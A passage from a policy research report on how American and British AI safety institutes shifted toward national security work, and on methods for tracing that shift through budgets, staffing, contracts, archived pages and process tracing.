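Both systems can miss joint work. British freedom-of-information law does not apply to GCHQ, and it exempts information that GCHQ supplies to other departments. If the agency gave the institute a list of attack methods to use in a test, the list would stay secret even in the institute's files. The science committee might be unable to see it, and the Intelligence and Security Committee might not be entitled to examine the institute. That committee has complained for years that security work has spread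 to departments outside its remit. The institute's habit of publishing makes the gap less serious, but the institute has no legal duty to publish.

### Public audit and regulation

Governments can also examine AI models through public law. In August 2026, the European Commission gained powers to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself, and order the company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the company can challenge the fine in the EU's courts. Much of the evidence remains confidential because it contains trade secrets, but the law's requirements are public, whereas the NSA compares a developer's model with a secret threshold.

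Illinois has put audits of AI developers into state law. The September accord between the White House and six companies also provides for an outside auditor, but Crowell & Moring describe it as a one-page document that the companies signed voluntarily. If an auditor found a serious fault and the company did nothing, a public authority could have grounds to act under a statute, while under the accord the company would mainly face embarrassment, and only if someone published the finding.

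A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would combine some of these ideas. It would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, where it would license independent auditors. Developers would have to hire one, though they would not have to follow its recommendations. This would give CAISI a legal role without making it part of an intelligence agency. But Transformer reported in July that the draft had little chance in the current Congress, largely because most Democrats objected to how far it would override state laws.

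Public regulators supervise companies, so they cannot replace the overseers of security agencies. The European AI Act excludes systems used solely for military, defense or national security purposes. An auditor in Illinois could ask a developer how it tests a model for dangerous abilities, but would have no authority to ask the NSA where it set the threshold or what it did with the model during its 30 days of early access. Only Congress, the courts and the inspectors general can ask the agency those questions.

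## Tracing the shift in budgets, staffing and contracts

Researchers usually can't order an agency to hand over its files, as Congress and the courts can, but they can read what agencies publish in the course of ordinary administration. Even an unannounced change, such as the AI desk in the earlier example, involves hiring people, paying for a model and changing who somebody reports to.

Researchers turn such records into evidence by *coding* them, which means sorting each one into categories under rules they wrote beforehand. A simple rule would count a job or budget item as security work if its description mentions an adversary, an attack or a weapon. Under this rule, a post for a chemist who tests whether chatbots help people make nerve agents would count, but one for a lawyer who tests whether chatbots give tenants good advice would not. A notice that mentions only "evaluating frontier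 models" belongs in a third category, for unclear cases. Two people should code the same records separately, because frequent disagreement would show that the rule is too vague.

| Record | American sources | British sources | What to code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Agencies' budget submissions; appropriations acts and the statements that explain them | Spending reviews; the Estimates that Parliament votes on; annual accounts | Sums requested, granted and spent each year; stated purpose |
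| Jobs and careers | USAJOBS; agencies' career pages; public profiles | Civil Service Jobs; UK AISI's career page; public profiles | Previous employer; clearance required; whether the duties assume an adversary |
| Contracts | USAspending.gov; SAM.gov; the Pentagon's daily notices | Find a Tender; Contracts Finder; departments' lists of payments | Buyer, seller, dates and purpose; ceiling and money committed, separately |
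| Structure | Organization charts; the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine | Departments' staff charts; the UK Government Web Archive | Who reports to whom; when the wording changed |

### Budgets

Budget figures can differ greatly from one stage of the process to the next. NIST (2025) asked for $831.9 million for fiscal 2026. Congress gave it $1.847 billion, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, although more than a third of that was for projects legislators had specified. A request is therefore good evidence of what an administration wants, but it doesn't reliably predict how much an agency will get.

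Agencies also don't spend money as evenly as they receive it. Funding for NIST's whole AI program rose by 10%, from $51 million in fiscal 2025 to $56 million in 2026. But the amount NIST legally committed was due to rise by 83%, from $38.2 million to $70.0 million. NIST probably had money left over from 2025, so commitments alone could give the false impression that AI work surged in the year after Lutnick renamed the testing center.

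CAISI's share is much smaller. The statement explaining the 2026 appropriation, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, allowed "up to" $10 million for the center and required "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research as a whole. The center's $10 million had not changed in three years, as FedScoop reported, so the total did not reflect its new name and mandate of June 2025.

For fiscal 2027, NIST asked to add $16 million to what it called CAISI's $11 million base. Of the increase, $11 million was for rapid tests of models' performance, vulnerabilities and "national security threats". The other $5 million was for research and published evaluations that would promote AI "that protects free speech and American values". The testing money should be classified as mixed, because performance tests may have nothing to do with security and NIST did not divide the sum further.

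Official documents can also disagree because of differences in accounting. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives CAISI's requested total as $28 million, while the submission gives $27 million. The slides seem to measure the increase from the 2026 appropriation, while the submission measures it from a base that already includes about $1 million for inflation. A researcher who mixed the two sets of figures would record a budget change that did not occur.

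British accounts report UK AISI's spending within larger totals. The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26* puts AI spending under the same heading as broadband and two regulators. The department also revised its total for the previous year after taking over cybersecurity staff from the Cabinet Office, so two official documents may give different figures for the same year. The institute's £240 million for four years is part of £2 billion for the government's AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, so adding the two figures would count the £240 million twice.

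### Is the British institute six or eight times richer?

AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* put the budget of CAISI's British counterpart at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer put it at almost six times. Either ratio can be calculated from official figures. Transformer also reported that the British institute had more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

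DSIT (2025) planned to give the institute £66 million (about $88 million) in 2025/26 and £60 million (about $80 million) in each of the next four years. These conversions use a rate of about $1.34 to the pound, based on Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converted £120 million into $161 million in October 2026.

AP counted only the $10 million from Congress. Transformer also counted a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies improve their computer systems. It spread the loan over two years, which brought its figure to $15 million. The table shows how many times larger the British budget is using each figure.

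| CAISI's funding | Against £66 million (2025/26) | Against £60 million (2026/27) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million, from Congress | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| $11 million, NIST's base figure | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| $15 million, with half the loan | 5.9 | 5.4 |

AP's one-eighth fits $10 million against the £60 million budget, and Transformer's "almost six" fits $15 million against £66 million. These matches are inferences, because neither outlet shows its calculation, and AP's figure would also fit $11 million against £66 million. Either way, the loan explains most of the gap between the two ratios. Leaving it out raises Transformer's ratio from 5.9 to 8.8, while using the later British year lowers it only to 5.4.

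The fiscal years don't match exactly either. The American one starts in October and the British one in April, so fiscal 2026 and 2025/26 overlap by only six months. Currency can cause a larger error. *AI on a budget*, an Australian news report by Dudley-Nicholson, gives the British institute's annual budget as "$120 million", apparently in Australian dollars. A reader who took these for American dollars would think the institute's budget was twelve times CAISI's.

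The British figures are also plans, and DSIT warned that actual spending might differ. Some of the money probably goes to outside researchers, since the AI Security Institute advertises more than £15 million in grants. CAISI gets help from testers at the NSA and the national laboratories, whose salaries other agencies pay. The ratio therefore compares two offices and is a poor measure of how much each government spends on testing models.

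The claim about staff is harder to confirm. DSIT (2026) reported that the institute had grown to "over a 100 technical staff", and NIST's budget table lists 93 posts for fiscal 2026. But the NIST figure covers its entire AI program, including people who work on standards outside the center, while the British figure leaves out non-technical staff. The similar totals therefore don't show that the two bodies are similar in size. A center of about 30 people would fit Transformer's ratio, but neither official figure confirms that number.

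All these ratios may soon be out of date. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute an additional £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the government paid the whole sum in one year, the institute's budget would triple to £180 million. If it spread the money over the three years after 2026/27, the budget would rise to £100 million a year.

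### Job notices and career histories

NIST's 2027 request lists 34 new posts for CAISI by title. Two are for a "Senior Cyber Offense Specialist". Another 14 are for research scientists, engineers and evaluation scientists, and the rest include a standards architect, computer specialists and administrators. Counting security jobs by title alone gives 6% of the posts, which is probably too low, because NIST wanted the expansion partly for work on cyber, chemical and biological threats, and some of the evaluation scientists would presumably do it. The duties in the eventual job notices would be better evidence.

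A request for a post also doesn't guarantee a hire. Congress may refuse the money, and NIST expected the 34 posts to provide the labor of only 25 full-time workers in the first year. An ideal study would follow each post from the budget request to the job notice to the person hired, and then check where that person had worked before.

Australia's government appointed Kate Conroy, the air force's AI lead, as general manager for AI governance at the country's AI Safety Institute. Dudley-Nicholson reports that an independent senator, David Pocock, asked why ministers had not announced the appointment. The institute kept "safety" in its name, so someone who tracked only names, and not career histories, would have missed a military hire. But an air force AI lead might have worked on ethics or on targeting, and a coder could not tell which from the title.

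Job notices also leave out people who move without applying. In October 2026 the White House was planning to bring over three senior officials from the American center, according to a report relayed by CNA. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited six months earlier to help manage the center. Such a move may not show up in a budget either. The budget of Kratsios's office was $8.0 million in both fiscal 2025 and 2026, and the request for 2027 was the same, according to the House Science Committee (2026). If the Commerce Department kept paying the three officials, neither its budget nor the office's would change.

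Public profiles are also biased because intelligence officers often leave their employer off them, so a coder may record "unknown" for the people who matter most.

### Contract databases

The American databases can be searched by buyer, seller and date, but they have no reliable category for AI. Researchers have to search for company names and keywords, so they miss models that an agency buys through another company. An intelligence agency that used Claude through Palantir might appear only as Palantir's customer. The Pentagon's daily notices generally leave out awards below $7.5 million, which would exclude OpenAI's $3.5 million of work for Cyber Command. The Pentagon's entries also reach the public database about 90 days late, so spending can seem to fall in the latest quarter when it has not.

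British contract databases cover civilian departments fairly well, but agencies can keep sensitive purchases out of them. A search for GCHQ's AI contracts would probably find little, whether or not it had bought anything.

Adding up contract ceilings causes a much bigger error. The Pentagon's four AI awards of July 2025 had ceilings totaling $800 million, 80 times CAISI's annual funding from Congress. Including OpenAI's June announcement, which apparently describes the same award, would raise the total to $1 billion. Yet by March 2026 the government had committed only about $2 million under OpenAI's agreement, or about 1% of its ceiling. If the other three had also started at 1%, which is only an assumption, all four would have come to about $8 million, less than CAISI's budget for one year.

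The Pentagon spends far more on AI than the center does. Its fiscal 2025 budget request included $1.8 billion for AI, which covers much more than language models. But that total cannot show whether the four awards made AI developers dependent on military money.

Researchers should record a contract's ceiling, the money committed and the money paid in separate columns. The money committed to a prototype can also understate spending, because a much larger production contract may follow. Searching for the same seller again after the prototype ends could find that contract.

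### Organization charts and archived pages

The two organization charts in NIST's 2027 submission, one current and one proposed, do not help trace a transfer of power because neither names CAISI. Charts at this level usually stop at the main offices. They also cannot show informal reporting lines, such as the one between the center's staff and the White House.

Archived web pages give better dates. If the Wayback Machine saved a page on Monday with an announcement and again on Friday without it, someone removed the announcement in between. The copies don't show who ordered the removal or why. For CAISI's deleted announcement of May 2026, the public learned that from a newspaper story a month later.

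Live web pages can be out of date. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's new government decided to disband DSIT and create a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to Computer Weekly. The footer of the web page for the letter that de Zoete and Burnikell sent Burnham on November 30, 2026, still described the institute as part of DSIT, so a coder who relied on it would miss the change. The reorganization also makes it harder to compare the institute's future budgets with its past ones.

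Old drafts and meeting papers can show changes that the final documents leave out. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, describes a November 2023 workshop on setting up the US institute. The proposed working groups included one on "Society and Technology", which later became "Safety & Security". She had asked for all the groups to address bias and discrimination. If the archived papers confirm her account, social questions were losing priority before "safety" was removed from the institute's name. Oduro works for an organization that studies the social effects of technology and wanted a different outcome, so a careful researcher would check her account against the two lists of groups.

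### Fixing the test in advance

With this many records, a determined researcher could find support for almost any story. The best protection is to write down the dates, the predictions and the conditions for failure before collecting anything.

For Britain, the central date is February 14, 2025, when Kyle announced the institute's new name. The institute was then 15 months old, so a fair study could compare those 15 months with the next 15. Without a fixed period, researchers might be tempted to extend the study to include another appointment from GCHQ.

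The next step is to state what each rival explanation predicts for a particular record, as the table does for the institute's budget. It uses the planned figures and the sums in Professional Security's *Budget comments*, a summary of the October 2026 budget. Because the results are already known, the table illustrates the method but is not a real test of the explanations.

| Explanation | What one would expect | What happened |
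|---|---|---|
| Agency routine | Funding grows as security work takes hold, without waiting for an incident | Planned funding fell from £66 million to £60 million after the renaming |
| More dangerous models | Funding jumps after alarming tests or incidents | The extra £120 million followed a summer of incidents |
| Party politics | Funding changes soon after a new government arrives | The extra money came from Burnham's new government |
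| Turf | Rival agencies win money for overlapping work | The cyber center received £70 million, and a new unit for rogue AI agents £40 million |
| Industrial policy | Support for domestic companies rises too | The unit that invests in British AI companies received an extra £140 million |

The timing fits greater danger better than routine as an explanation, because the institute's planned budget shrank slightly until the incidents. Politics remains a possible explanation, since a new government took office in the same year. The cyber center's funding is consistent with either the turf explanation or the Paris School's account.

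Comparison with an agency that kept its name helps to separate the effects of renaming from those of better models, which affect every country. Canada is a reasonable choice because it belongs to the Five Eyes and created its AI Safety Institute in November 2024. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) lists detecting deepfakes, studying the risks of autonomous agents and reducing bias against speakers of minority dialects among the institute's projects. Britain's renamed institute had given up work on bias, but Canada's work on it shows that greater danger alone did not force every government to drop the subject.

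The comparison is far from perfect. The Canadian institute has an initial budget of C$50 million over five years and sends part of its research to universities, so professors have more influence over what it studies. It also has a joint project on AI alignment with the British institute, so the two are not fully independent. It shares the acronym CAISI with the American center, and a careless search will mix their records.

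Finally, the researcher should decide, before seeing the results, which ones would count against securitization. One possible rule is to reject it if fewer than three of the five signs appear within the 15 months, or if the changes disappear when a single official leaves. Someone else might choose a stricter rule. In Britain, faster publication would count against securitization, while the loss of bias research would count for it.

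Guo and Zhang applied one method to three governments, so their study is a model for part of this work, though they counted words instead of staff or money.

### Following one case step by step

Counting can show that two changes happened together. To find out whether one caused the other, political scientists often use *process tracing*, in which they break a single case into steps and ask what evidence each step should have left. An explanation that fails a *hoop test* is rejected, but passing does not prove it. Finding a *smoking gun* nearly proves an explanation, but failing to find one does little to disprove it.

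The claim that cooperation with security agencies, not Kyle's speech, turned the British institute toward security passes a hoop test, because the cooperation began before the speech. In November 2024 the government launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research with an initial £8 million. According to Civil Service World's *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research*, the partners included GCHQ and what was still the AI Safety Institute.

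The institute's published results already leaned toward security in May 2024, so the laboratory cannot have started the shift. If security agencies did, they must have done so through an earlier contact, possibly the national security figures on the institute's advisory board. Minutes in which those figures asked the institute to stop testing for bias would be direct evidence for this explanation. If no such minutes have been published, that is only weak evidence against it, since boards rarely publish discussions of that kind.

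The same method can test whether alarm over Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 led the American administration to seek more money for CAISI. In Gates and Szakal's calendar, NIST's request for fiscal 2028 passes through the Commerce Department and the White House during fiscal 2026. On the same schedule, the 2027 request probably took shape in 2025, months before Anthropic announced the model. White House officials could still have raised the figure late, and a draft from 2025 would help show whether they did.

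### The bias from secret budgets

All four kinds of record leave out secret work, and this gap grows as security agencies take over more of the work. Suppose a government spends $20 million a year on testing AI models for security risks, a quarter of it through secret budgets. Researchers can see $15 million. Three years later it spends $40 million, three-quarters of it in secret, so the spending they can see has fallen by a third, to $10 million, even though the total has doubled.

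Britain's intelligence budget is large enough to absorb a change of this kind. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) announced that funding for the intelligence agencies would rise by £600 million in real terms, and gave the increase as a single total. The AI Security Institute's annual budget is £60 million, a tenth of that increase. If ministers moved its tests to GCHQ, researchers could see the £60 million leave the civilian budget but not where it went. In the United States, researchers could not trace a similar move into the NSA's budget.

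The bias also affects which cases people study. UK AISI and CAISI get most of the attention because, as civilian bodies, they leave plenty of records. A study limited to them will tend to find that the shift is partial, since an agency that had shifted completely would have left too few records to study.

Researchers can partly correct for this by looking for public work that stops. NIST's 2027 submission sets a target of eight published reports on frontier models in 2027 with the extra money and four without it. If the halt of June 2026 continued and the center published nothing in 2027 despite receiving the extra money, the missed target would be good evidence of growing secrecy, because NIST set the target itself.

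However, researchers need a strict rule for missing records, or every gap will seem to confirm the theory. A gap should count as support for the theory only if the agency used to publish regularly, the change has a known date, and separate evidence shows that the work continued without being made public. The halt at CAISI meets these conditions fairly well, since officials told reporters that testing continued inside the government. If an agency never published its tests, researchers should code the gap as unknown.
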